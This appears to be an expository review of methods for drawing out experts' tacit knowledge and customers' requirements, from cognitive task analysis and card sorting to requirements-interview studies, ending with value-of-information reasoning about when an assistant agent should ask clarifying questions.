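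Surgical training relies heavily on experts giving complete descriptions of procedures, as Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, point out. Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. One researcher then interviewed each surgeon using *cognitive task analysis*, a set of methods for uncovering the thinking behind a skilled task. From the interviews, the team drew up a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, which the paper counts as 14 in some places and 16 in others. They compared the films with these lists:

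| Share of the list covered while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting any mention of what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps, counting only explanations of how to do them | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions | 43% | 25% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues blame automatic skill for the omissions. But their lists came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one surgeon must have been able to state each missing item when asked. The study could not have detected knowledge that none of them could express. Some items, such as obtaining the patient's consent and checking the equipment, also look more like things a teacher might think too obvious to mention.

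People who design training often say that experts omit about 70% of what they know. The closest support here is *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), which examined how three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. Interviews with three more surgeons helped establish a full list of steps. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 73% of the decisions and 51% of the actions, or 60% of all 46 items. The 70% figure is therefore about right for the knowledge and decisions behind this operation, but too high for the operation as a whole. The study covered only three teachers and five decisions, so it is a poor basis for a general rule about experts.

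In the same experiment, experts described 44% of the items when the interviewer simply asked them to recall the procedure and 66% after prompting, so the average expert still missed a third of the list. This kind of questioning also takes a long time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their analysis of the colonoscopy. Militello (2026) reviews more than 30 years of work on these methods and describes a version for practitioners who have not studied psychology.

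### When people can report their own thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted that many reports of thinking are unreliable but argued that the cause is often what the researcher asks for. They held that people can report information they have attended to, and do so best while it is still in short-term memory. Someone doing mental arithmetic can easily say the numbers as they come to mind. Describing a mental picture of a route takes extra work, because the person has to put the picture into words, but this needn't change the thinking. If the researcher asks for reasons, or for anything else the person would not normally attend to, the person has to infer an answer, and the question may change how they do the task.

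Reports are therefore most trustworthy when people make them during the task or just after it, about one particular occasion, and describe what they had in mind rather than why they acted. Ericsson and Simon also put more trust in specific answers. Someone who only agrees that they broke a problem into smaller goals could be guessing, but someone who names the goals is probably remembering them, if those goals fit the other evidence. Interviewing experts is difficult because they do well-practised tasks with little attention, so they may have few intermediate thoughts to report.

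*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats Nisbett and Wilson and Ericsson and Simon as typical of two polarised positions on introspection. They differ sharply over how far researchers should rely on people's reports of their own thinking, but they largely agree about Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. On Ericsson and Simon's account, the shoppers had probably never attended to the stockings' position as a reason for their choice, so being asked for a reason forced them to make one up. Both positions favour asking an expert "What were you looking at?" over "Why did you do that?"

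Shadbolt nevertheless recommends "why" questions, because the answers can turn a remark into a rule. One geologist said he would look at the size of a rock's grains. When asked why, he explained that fine-grained rocks cooled quickly near the surface and coarse-grained rocks cooled slowly deeper down. He may not think about cooling when he identifies a rock, but that matters much less to a knowledge engineer than to a psychologist, because the engineer can check the rule against other rocks.

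### Ways of drawing knowledge out

Knowledge engineers have developed techniques that give an expert something more specific to respond to than a general question. Shadbolt calls some of these techniques natural, because they resemble what experts already do, and others contrived.

*Thinking aloud* is a natural technique in which the expert talks while working on a real problem, and an analyst then breaks the transcript into observations, inferences and actions. In one of Shadbolt's transcripts, a geologist picks up a specimen, remarks that it is coarse-grained and almost at once names it as Shap granite, a rock that "everybody's seen". He describes the pink crystals, clear quartz and flakes of black mica only after naming it. The recording preserves this order, which he might have reversed if he had explained his reasoning afterwards. It can't show whether he used the later details to identify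 the rock or was just pointing them out. Thinking aloud is also tiring, covers few cases and can make the expert perform worse, as happens to drivers who try to monitor their every action.

The *critical decision method*, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed, starts from a real incident that the expert remembers. Suppose a fire officer once ordered a crew out of a burning house. The interviewer first gets the story, then goes back through it three times:

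1. The interviewer builds a timeline and marks the points at which the officer made a decision.
2. The interviewer asks what the officer could see, hear and smell at each point, and whether it brought an earlier fire to mind.
3. The interviewer asks what the officer would have done if the smoke had looked different, and what mistake a novice might have made.

A session takes around two hours. Its questions concern one occasion, as Ericsson and Simon would want, but the memory may be old, and Shadbolt has seen experts in busy jobs merge several incidents into one. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues instead interviewed anaesthetists about simulated emergencies. This allowed them to study 102 people, far more than usual. With a simulation, the interviewer also knows what actually happened.

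*Card sorting* is a contrived technique. The interviewer writes the names of things in the expert's field on cards, and the expert sorts them into piles, names the piles, then shuffles the cards and sorts them again on a different basis. One geologist sorted 18 rocks seven times, by features such as grain size, colour and density. The results show which distinctions are still missing. Dunite, lherzolite and peridotite were in the same pile in all seven sorts, so the interviewer would need to ask what separates them. The results can also reveal mistakes. Rhyolite appears among the coarse-grained rocks, although the expert put every other rock that formed at the surface among the fine-grained ones. Rhyolite is fine-grained, so the expert or whoever typed the table probably made a mistake.

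In the *repertory grid*, a method that grew out of the psychologist George Kelly's work in the 1950s, an interviewer asks an expert to compare examples three at a time. The interviewer might ask a geologist how two of granite, gabbro and basalt are alike and different from the third. The geologist could answer that granite and gabbro are coarse while basalt is fine, and then rate all the other rocks on a scale from coarse to fine. Asking about the same three again might produce a scale from light to dark, because gabbro and basalt are both darker than granite. The finished grid has a row for each scale and a column for each rock, and a program can look for rocks or scales with similar ratings. The expert doesn't have to say which features matter in general, which is much harder.

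In *laddering*, the interviewer moves around a hierarchy by asking for examples of a category, alternatives to an example, or the key difference between two things. One geologist listed dolerite and granodiorite as medium-grained rocks and, when asked how to tell them apart, said it depended on the quartz. In *twenty questions*, the interviewer has a problem in mind and the expert asks for the information needed to solve it. One lighting expert, trying to design an inspection system, learned by asking questions that the task was to find pencil marks on dark wood, then said contrast would be a problem. The questions and their order show what the expert considers important without the interviewer having to ask.

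### Comparing the techniques

*The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews experiments from the late 1980s and early 1990s in which researchers at Nottingham University and their partners compared several of these techniques. In the main design, each participant either had an interview or thought aloud, and then did either card sorting or laddering. The researchers turned everything they learned into simple if–then rules, then divided the number of clauses by the minutes spent running the session and writing it up. For example, a 30-minute card sort that produced 80 clauses and took 10 minutes to write up would score 2 clauses a minute. A 30-minute think-aloud session that produced as many clauses but took 130 minutes to write up would score 0.5.

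Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, used this approach with eight experts in each of two fields, flint tools and pottery, and found that thinking aloud was the least efficient technique. Across the experiments, card sorting and laddering did well and often produced knowledge that the natural techniques had missed. Experts may not realise this. *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, by Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, compared an interview, twenty questions and card sorting in industrial lighting. Shadbolt cites it as showing that an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its value.

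The results are less favourable to card sorting than they look. Counting clauses gives higher scores to techniques with tidy output, whether or not the clauses matter, and thinking aloud did capture knowledge that was hard to get by other means. Most of the tasks were also identification or diagnosis, which suit a technique based on putting things into categories, so the results are little evidence of what would work best with a fire officer.

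In an earlier experiment with 32 geology students, the researchers could compare the answers with a complete account of the subject. Each student's sessions covered only about 30% of it, although the students who thought aloud rarely misidentified a rock. Like the surgeons, they evidently knew a good deal that they didn't mention. The students' combined answers covered the subject well, so asking several people recovered much of what each had left out. Asking several people helps less with a principal's own wishes, which others may not share.

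Burton and colleagues also put people who knew nothing about a field through the same process, and they produced plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. Nisbett and Wilson would expect this, since people are good at making up reasonable explanations. So an interviewer can't judge a session by how many sensible rules it produces, and somebody has to test the rules on cases.

### Unsaid and unsayable

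Researchers often use "tacit" both for knowledge that nobody has mentioned and for knowledge that nobody can express. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that "cannot be represented at all", but then says that experts can put it into words when asked about it or when working on the relevant problem. The sociologist Harry Collins separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* describes one kind, *relational* tacit knowledge, as tacit "for no deep reason". The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know. Most of the surgeons' omissions could be relational, since at least one surgeon supplied each missing item in an interview.

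*Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in the abilities of the body and brain, like riding a bicycle. According to Polanyi's formula for staying upright, a cyclist who starts to tip should turn towards that side, on a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. Nobody can ride by consulting this formula, although a fast enough robot might, so Collins counts somatic knowledge as something people could in principle make explicit. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of his account, objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on how a human cyclist knows how to ride. The objection is a good one for elicitation, because the formula came from studying the task, and interviewing cyclists would not have produced it. Similarly, one line of arithmetic describes the sugar factory almost completely, but people could learn to run it without being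 able to answer questions about it.

*Collective* tacit knowledge comes from taking part in the life of a group. Collins thinks that machines could do much of a master baker's work but not judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He does not expect anyone to make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a scientific explanation of social life might one day change this. A principal's intent often includes such standards, as when a client wants a letter to be firm without being rude.

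Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks the knowledge. An interviewer therefore can't tell from a missing answer whether the expert could have given it, and can only find out by trying a better question, a remembered case or a set of cards. If these all fail, the expert may still be able to show what they can't explain. For example, a baker who can't define an acceptable loaf can still sort a tray of loaves into those to sell and those to throw away.

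## What analysts learned from interviewing customers about software

An interviewer can only ask a better question after noticing that something is missing. Software analysts have studied how to notice these gaps, because they have to find out what customers want from programs that don't exist yet, and customers often leave things out without realising it.

In a requirements interview, an analyst talks to a customer about the program they want and the work it will be part of. A structured interview follows a fixed list of questions, an unstructured one lets the customer talk freely, and a semi-structured one falls in between. The analyst's write-up eventually becomes a specification that developers can build from. *Learning from Mistakes* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2018) describes a master's course in which students turned three interviews into minutes, then use cases (step-by-step accounts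 of someone using the program), and finally a full specification.

*The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) points out that analysts have to search for requirements and fit them together, not just write down exactly what customers say. The paper draws on interviews with 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies. They usually combined several techniques on a project and relied most on meetings and workshops, except when the project was small. Much of the research on elicitation concerns a simpler situation, in which one analyst talks to one customer.

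### Confusion as a clue

Ferrari and colleagues based their account of how analysts understand customers on 34 unstructured interviews. One of the researchers played the analyst in all of them. The customers were 11 specialists in fields such as medicine, agronomy and property valuation, and seven software engineers, and each brought at least one idea for a new product. The analyst noted every remark he found ambiguous, 232 in all. A remark counted as ambiguous if he understood it differently from how the customer meant it, or could not understand it at all. The researchers sorted these remarks into five types:

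| Type | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation unclarity | The analyst could not give the words a meaning | An app for repainting a room on screen should change the wall's colour "taking light into account". The customer wanted to keep the natural shading. |
| Acceptance unclarity | The words made sense but did not fit what the analyst already understood | A customer who wanted to know when the next bus would arrive also wanted to know where it was. He planned to travel another way if it was stuck in traffic. |
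| Multiple understanding | More than one meaning fitted | A dashboard would cover specific "areas", which could be places or subjects. The customer meant places. |
| Detected incorrect disambiguation | The analyst chose a wrong meaning but saw that it did not fit | Players of a fitness game would "create" a character. The analyst thought they would pick one at the start, but the character was supposed to develop with their exercise. |
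| Undetected incorrect disambiguation | The analyst chose a wrong meaning that did fit | An automatic baby swing should "change". The analyst thought of its speed, but the customer meant its direction. |

The analyst discovered his mistake about the swing only when the customer mentioned choosing a sequence of movements, three one way and two another. The data include only misreadings that something later contradicted, because nobody noticed the others. Some of the confusion came from vague words, but most of it arose because a remark conflicted with the analyst's understanding of the project.

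In one interview, an inconsistency in the customer's answers changed the purpose of the product. A physician wanted software that would suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. He said that family doctors sent too many patients with skin complaints to dermatologists, and he and the analyst agreed that the software should reduce these visits. The analyst then asked which unnecessary visits were most common. One of the physician's examples was that he often saw patients who had received an antihistamine when they needed an antibiotic, which was a problem of misdiagnosis rather than unnecessary visits. When the analyst pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said that the main aim was to help family doctors recognise when a condition could be severe. The two aims could lead to very different programs, since software that is good at spotting severe conditions might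 well send more patients to dermatologists.

Ferrari and colleagues treat the new aim as something neither man had known beforehand, but the physician may have known it all along without saying so, or decided on it during those ten seconds. In any case, he had already agreed with the analyst on a different aim, and he corrected it only when his own example contradicted it.

Ferrari and colleagues argue that ambiguity, though a defect in a requirements document, is useful in an interview because asking about it often brings out tacit knowledge. By their count, 91% of the ambiguities in interviews with software engineers and 96% of those in interviews with specialists led to something that the customer had failed to convey or that neither side had known. With the engineers this was usually a requirement, and with the specialists it was usually a fact about their field.

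These percentages are less impressive than they look. The researchers define tacit knowledge as anything relevant that the customer knows but does not pass on, for whatever reason, so clearing up almost any misunderstanding would count as uncovering it. They also conducted the interviews, invented the categories and judged the results themselves, and they warn against generalizing from the figures. They did not compare questions prompted by confusion with questions from another source, such as a good checklist. Confusion also can't help with subjects that nobody raises. In one interview, the customer and the analyst discussed the functions and safety of a smart lift at length, but neither thought of certification.

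### A second listener

An analyst who overlooks a confusing remark may lose a chance to learn something. In *Interview Review* (2017), Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues tested whether someone listening to a recording would catch what the analyst had missed. Students interviewed each other about ideas for new software, and two of the researchers, one of them a professional analyst, listened to ten of the recordings. They noted which remarks they found ambiguous and which the student analyst had evidently found ambiguous.

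Together, the reviewers and student analysts noticed 82 ambiguities. The reviewers alone noticed 38 (46%), the student analysts alone noticed 23 (28%), and both groups noticed 21 (26%). The two reviewers also differed in what they found ambiguous. This suggests that a second listener is useful partly because people get confused by different things, and not just because the listener is more skilled.

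The reviewers were much more experienced than the students, however, and the students had little reason to try hard, since nobody graded their interviews. A student who noticed an ambiguity but didn't ask about it would also have counted as missing it. The researchers had not yet taken the reviewers' questions back to the customers, so the study can't show how many of those questions would have revealed anything important. Reviewing was also slow. One reviewer spent 5 hours on 2 hours and 37 minutes of recordings, and the other spent more than 8.

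### Beginners' mistakes

On the course that Bano and colleagues studied, 110 students in 28 groups interviewed a business owner, played each time by the same researcher. The researchers observed each group's first interview, which lasted 15 minutes, and identified 34 different mistakes in seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Question formulation | Asking "What are your expectations?", which was too vague to answer |
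| Question omission | Not asking how the business currently worked |
| Order of questions | Asking how to measure success before asking what the owner wanted |
| Communication skills | Asking the same question twice because nobody had listened to the answer |
| Analyst behaviour | Rushing, or laughing from embarrassment |
| Customer interaction | Promoting their own ideas after the owner had disagreed |
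| Teamwork and planning | Interrupting one another |

The most common mistake was asking vague questions, which 21 student groups did. Nineteen groups finished without summarising what they had learned, 16 did not try to put the owner at ease, and 12 failed to find out who else had a stake in the system. The students had already attended a lecture that covered common mistakes, so a warning is evidently not enough to prevent them.

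Some of the mistakes carried over into the students' notes. One group asked, "what do you think is the better performance", and recorded as the answer that the owner hoped customers could track their requests online. That may be a real requirement, but it has nothing to do with performance. Bano and colleagues observed that groups that asked poor questions or left questions out generally also wrote poor minutes, though they don't claim that one caused the other.

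They advised students to build rapport first, then ask about the existing process, its problems and the need for a new system, and end with a summary that the customer can correct. Practice with feedback seems to help with some of this. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2023), by Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 43 people looked for mistakes in their own and each other's interviews before conducting another. In the later interview, the participants made far fewer easily fixed mistakes, such as leaving out the summary, but had more trouble changing how they behaved towards the customer.

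### Which techniques work

In *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation* (2001), Browne and Rogich remarked that surprisingly little research had measured how well elicitation techniques work. Davis, Dieste and colleagues reviewed the existing experiments in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2006) and concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques, while card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to be less effective.

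This seems to conflict with the Nottingham experiments on expert knowledge, in which card sorting did well, but those experiments used tasks and scoring that favoured it. A customer describing a new program has to explain much more than how things should be grouped. The evidence is also hard to combine. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, searched more widely and found 564 publications but could not pool the results with the usual statistical methods.

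Aranda and colleagues describe two small experiments that support the preference for structure. With 30 participants, Agarwal and Tanniru found that novices using structured interviews did better than both novices and experienced people using unstructured ones. With 20 participants, Marakas and Elam found that people identified more requirements with a semi-structured method than with an unstructured interview.

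Too much structure can make interviewers miss details, though. One of Bano and colleagues' reviewers thought this had happened to a group that followed textbook advice too closely instead of departing from its script. The confusions that Ferrari and colleagues found useful also came up while customers were talking freely. A semi-structured interview is probably the best default because it leaves room for both structure and free talk.

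The kind of prompt matters too. Pitts and Browne (2007), in *Improving requirements elicitation*, studied procedural prompts, which encourage the customer to think about the problem in a particular way. For example, an analyst might ask a shop owner to talk through a day when a delivery went wrong, or to think of reasons why a proposed feature might fail. According to Bano and colleagues, these prompts led to more successful interviews than interrogative ones (who, what, when, where, how and why). They also report that, in *The Influence of Analyst Communication in IS Projects* (2013), analysts who encouraged concrete examples were more likely to get satisfactory requirements. Both results fit McDermott's experience at Digital, where experts remembered missing rules when they saw a particular mistake.

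### What the analyst knows, and who the customer is

An analyst who knows the customer's field can skip elementary questions, but may also assume too much. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2016), tested how much this knowledge helps. Fourteen master's students in Madrid each conducted two interviews of up to 30 minutes, one about a text-messaging app and one about a control system for a battery-recycling plant. Two researchers, A and B, played the customers after studying a detailed description of each system. Each student then wrote a report, and a researcher counted how many of the 50 or so items in the description it included. After a course in requirements engineering, 13 of the students did the same with two new systems. The reports contained these average shares of the items:

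| System | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Text messaging (familiar), before the course | 28% | 48% |
| Battery recycling (unfamiliar), before the course | 25% | 51% |
| Share trading (unfamiliar), after the course | 40% | 62% |
| University enrolment (familiar), after the course | 46% | 85% |

Neither round alone showed a statistically significant effect of familiarity, but the two together showed a small benefit. The choice of customer made a much bigger difference, which Aranda and colleagues later put at 26 percentage points. That difference reflects more than personality, since the interviews with A were in English, a second language for A and nearly all the students, while those with B were in Spanish, their native language. Scores rose after the course, but the students had also had more practice by then, and the systems were different.

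Other experiments help explain why familiarity makes so little difference. In one by Hadar and colleagues, students who knew the field asked more specific questions, but some who knew it well underperformed because they skipped questions that seemed obvious. Niknafs studied teams brainstorming requirements and found some inconclusive support for including people who didn't know the field. Outsiders have more reason to ask about things that everyone else takes for granted.

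### Planting a false requirement

An analyst may also introduce a mistake that the customer then repeats. In psychology, the *misinformation effect* is the tendency to recall false information heard after an event instead of what was originally seen or learned. Appan and Browne (2012) tested for this effect in analysts' questioning and found that people gave less accurate requirements when the analyst introduced false information. The effect was stronger in interviews than in surveys.

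Suppose an analyst says to a warehouse manager, "since you check the stock every week", when the staff check it every day. The manager might later describe a weekly check as part of the process. The analyst would probably take this as confirmation, having forgotten that they suggested it.

Something similar happened in an interview that Bano and colleagues observed. A student's explanation of security frightened the owner into raising security concerns that the project did not call for. The student had influenced what the owner asked for rather than her memory of a fact.

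An analyst's false assumption doesn't always mislead the customer. Ferrari and colleagues interviewed an art historian who wanted software to help attribute paintings. The analyst asked whether his pictures were .jpg or .tiff files, and he replied that there was no digital archive. Many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, which he hadn't thought worth mentioning. The analyst's mistake led him to mention this important fact, probably because he knew the archives too well to be misled. People may be easier to mislead about details they are less sure of.

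The closing summary that Bano and colleagues recommend lets the customer correct a misunderstanding, but it works less well against planted information, because the customer may now believe it. Surveys are less vulnerable to this problem, so an analyst could collect basic facts in writing before the interview. A recording would also let a second listener check who first mentioned a requirement. Where a fact matters, the analyst can look for another source. In a case from Ferrari and colleagues, an engineer told the analyst about a purchasing regulation but turned out not to know what it required. More questions to the engineer would not have helped, because the analyst needed the text of the regulation or somebody who knew it.

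### Students and working analysts

Students conducted the interviews in *Interview Review* and made the mistakes that Bano and colleagues catalogued. The Madrid results on familiarity also came from students. In Ferrari and colleagues' 34 interviews, the customers were real specialists, but a single researcher conducted every interview. Palomares and colleagues asked experienced practitioners how they work, which doesn't show how much those practitioners uncover in their own interviews.

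These findings may not apply to professionals if experience makes analysts much better. Hickey and Davis write in *Elicitation Technique Selection* that very experienced analysts seem to be more successful, and that others often choose a technique because it is the only one they know. But the 2006 review by Davis, Hickey and colleagues found that experience did not appear to matter. Pitts and Browne studied 54 working analysts, who averaged 11 years' experience. According to Aranda and colleagues, the analysts' years of experience had no bearing on the number, breadth or depth of the requirements they obtained.

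Aranda and colleagues' study combined 12 experiments, with 124 participants who had 0 to 30 years of experience. For the battery-recycling plant, experience explained only 2% of the variation in the results. For the messaging app, each year of interviewing experience was associated with a gain of about 4.4 percentage points, and each year of professional work with a loss of about 2.6. Both messaging-app results narrowly missed statistical significance and came from only 29 people, at most one of whom had five or more years of interviewing experience.

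The findings from students may therefore apply to professionals better than expected, at least in simple interviews. But the customers in these experiments had learned a fixed list of requirements and answered every question truthfully. The practitioners in Palomares and colleagues' study named changing needs and priorities as a major difficulty. Experienced analysts may be better at dealing with customers who change their minds, and an experiment with a fixed list could not detect that.

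## When a question is worth asking

Interviewers don't have time to ask everything, and customers may leave if they are asked too many pointless questions. According to decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, a question is worth asking if the expected improvement in what the questioner does next outweighs the time and patience the question takes.

### The value of an answer

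The *value of information* is the best expected outcome after the answer, minus the best expected outcome now. "Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, with likelier ones counting for more. M R and colleagues write the value of asking question *a* after a conversation *h* as:

V(a | h) = E_o [ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here *o* is the answer, *y* is a possible action or output of the agent, U(y) is how good *y* would be for the principal, and E is the expected value. In the first half of the formula, the agent picks the best *y* after hearing the answer, and in the second half it picks without it. The agent should ask only if the difference exceeds the burden of asking, which is mostly the principal's time and patience.

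Suppose an agent has to book the train to the conference and doesn't know whether the traveller wants the cheapest train or the earliest. It puts the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, and rates the possible results out of 10:

| | Traveller wants the cheapest (0.6) | Traveller wants the earliest (0.4) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the cheapest | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Book the earliest | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |

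If the agent acts now, it should book the cheapest train, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. A reliable answer would let it book the right train in either case, which is worth 10, so the question is worth 3.2. If having to answer reduces the value to the traveller by 0.5, the agent should ask.

Suppose that answers are right only 80% of the time, perhaps because the traveller is replying in a hurry. The agent will hear "cheapest" with probability 0.56 (0.48 when it is true and 0.08 when it is a mistake). Booking the cheapest train then contributes 0.48 × 10 + 0.08 × 2 = 4.96. The agent will hear "earliest" with probability 0.44, and booking the earliest train then contributes 0.32 × 10 + 0.12 × 4 = 3.68. The total is 8.64, so the question is worth 1.84. Once accuracy falls to about 53%, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would do just as well by booking the cheapest train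 whatever the traveller said.

A question also loses value as the agent becomes surer of the answer. If the agent were 95% sure that the traveller wanted the cheapest train, booking it without asking would be worth 9.6. Even a perfectly reliable answer would then add only 0.4, which is less than the value lost by asking.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people act and when they ask. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Booking the cheapest train brings no regret 60% of the time and a regret of 8 the other 40%, so its expected regret is 3.2. A reliable answer would remove all of that regret, so the answer is worth 3.2.

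Free information can't have negative value for an agent that reasons perfectly, because the agent can always ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the conditions his proof requires. Besides the information being free, the agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to go without information, since evidence can mislead. Exact updating also takes too much computation for any real agent to manage in general, so real agents meet Good's conditions only approximately.

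### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Another way to choose questions is by *information gain*, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The agent's uncertainty about whether the traveller wants the cheapest or the earliest train is 0.97 bits. If it has no idea whether the traveller prefers to face forwards or backwards, that uncertainty is 1 bit. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore ask about the seat first. But if the train doesn't take seat reservations, the agent can't use the answer, so the value of the question is zero.

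Information gain is easier to calculate, because the agent doesn't need to estimate how good each outcome would be. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that it is a special case of the value of information, in which the only reward is for holding a confident belief about the user's intent. They compared the two rules using REVOIR, a method that makes a language model apply the value of information without any extra training. In a test on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR worked as follows:

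1. The model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It proposes five clarifying questions and imagines how a user with each of the five intents would reply.
3. It estimates how good its final answer would be after each reply.
4. It asks the best question if the expected result, less the cost of reading and replying, is better than answering now. Otherwise it answers.

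With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's highest correctness score was 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The version that used information gain peaked just under 0.54, even though it asked up to nine questions when given a generous budget. This gap in accuracy is too small to mean much, and a method that sampled 20 responses at each turn and chose among them scored slightly higher than either. The saving in questions is more convincing. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, rules based on reducing uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR to reach similar accuracy.

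The difference was larger in a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook for users with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users in both tests, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues can't say how well REVOIR's estimates of a question's drawbacks and benefits would suit real people.

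### Acting, asking or leaving someone alone

A question interrupts the person, who may not want any help. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) uses LookOut to address this problem. LookOut was a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, it estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

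Opening the calendar is the best option if the person wants an appointment and usually the worst if they don't. Asking is in between either way. The expected values of acting, asking and doing nothing form three straight lines when plotted against the probability that the person wants help, and the points where the lines cross give two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two and acted above the upper one.

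The train booking has two thresholds as well. If answers are reliable and each question takes off 0.5 points, asking is worth 9.5 points whatever the traveller wants, so the agent should ask if it thinks the probability that the traveller wants the cheapest train is between about 8% and 94%. It needs more certainty to book the cheapest train without asking than to book the earliest, because a mistaken booking loses 8 points for the cheapest train and only 6 for the earliest.

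The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in another task, so LookOut should then require a higher probability that the user wants help before it acts. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before the program offered help, so LookOut waited longer on those. If the user didn't answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

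Several of Horvitz's 12 principles concern what to do when the program is unsure. One is to do less but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the person choose. A booking agent could show three suitable trains instead of asking an abstract question about price and speed.

Another principle is to make wrong guesses easy to correct, which can remove the need to ask. Suppose the traveller can exchange a ticket for free within an hour of booking, and requesting an exchange takes as much effort as answering a question. Asking first takes 0.5 units of effort every time. Booking the cheapest train and waiting for a complaint takes 0.5 only when the guess is wrong, or 0.2 on average. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests with the small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users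 could correct its answers. This approach depends on the user noticing the mistake in time, so it fails if the traveller doesn't read the confirmation.

Someone also has to assign a number to the user's annoyance. LookOut had default values that users could change, or they could set the two thresholds directly. REVOIR penalizes messages that exceed a word limit. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies the rule to language-model agents, subtracts a fixed penalty for each question and stops when no remaining question is worth more than that. These are all crude measures of patience, but an agent that ignores annoyance has no reason to stop while any useful question remains.

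### Questions that pay off only together

The calculations so far assume that the agent asks one question and then acts. This can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) shows this with a small example.

Suppose six outcomes are arranged in a ring. On a scale from 0 to 1, the user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each. The system doesn't know which two the user prefers. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75 or one of six gambles, each with an equal chance of leading to either of two neighbouring outcomes. Without more information, every gamble is worth 0.35, so the system should choose the safe option.

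Suppose the system asks whether the user loves outcome 6. If the answer is yes, the other favourite could still be outcome 5 or outcome 1, and the best gamble is worth only about 0.73. The safe option is still better, as it is after any other single question, so a system that looks only one question ahead values every question at zero and asks none. But a second question after that "yes" would identify the pair and raise the expected result to 0.95. Three well-chosen, reliably answered questions are always enough, and in Boutilier's example each subtracts only 0.02 from the result.

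Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a model of repeated decisions in which the agent can't see the true state of things and has to infer it from evidence. In elicitation, the hidden state is what the user wants. At each turn the agent either asks a question, which costs something and may get a wrong answer, or makes its final choice. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the value of being in a state of belief *b* is:

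V(b) = the larger of
- the best expected outcome of choosing now, and
- the highest value, over all questions q, of Σ P(answer) × V(b after the answer) − cost(q)

V appears on both sides of the equation, so the value of a question includes the value of whatever the agent might ask next. This also makes V very hard to calculate. Boutilier's program needed more than three hours of preparation for a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions. It could then choose each question in a fraction of a second, but its approximations were rough, and it often went in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

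Language-model agents have mostly avoided the calculation. REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that this is short-sighted, and it means REVOIR could fail on Boutilier's ring. For example, the answer to "Is anyone travelling with you?" may change nothing by itself, but the agent may need it before asking whether that companion has a railcard.

### Assistance games

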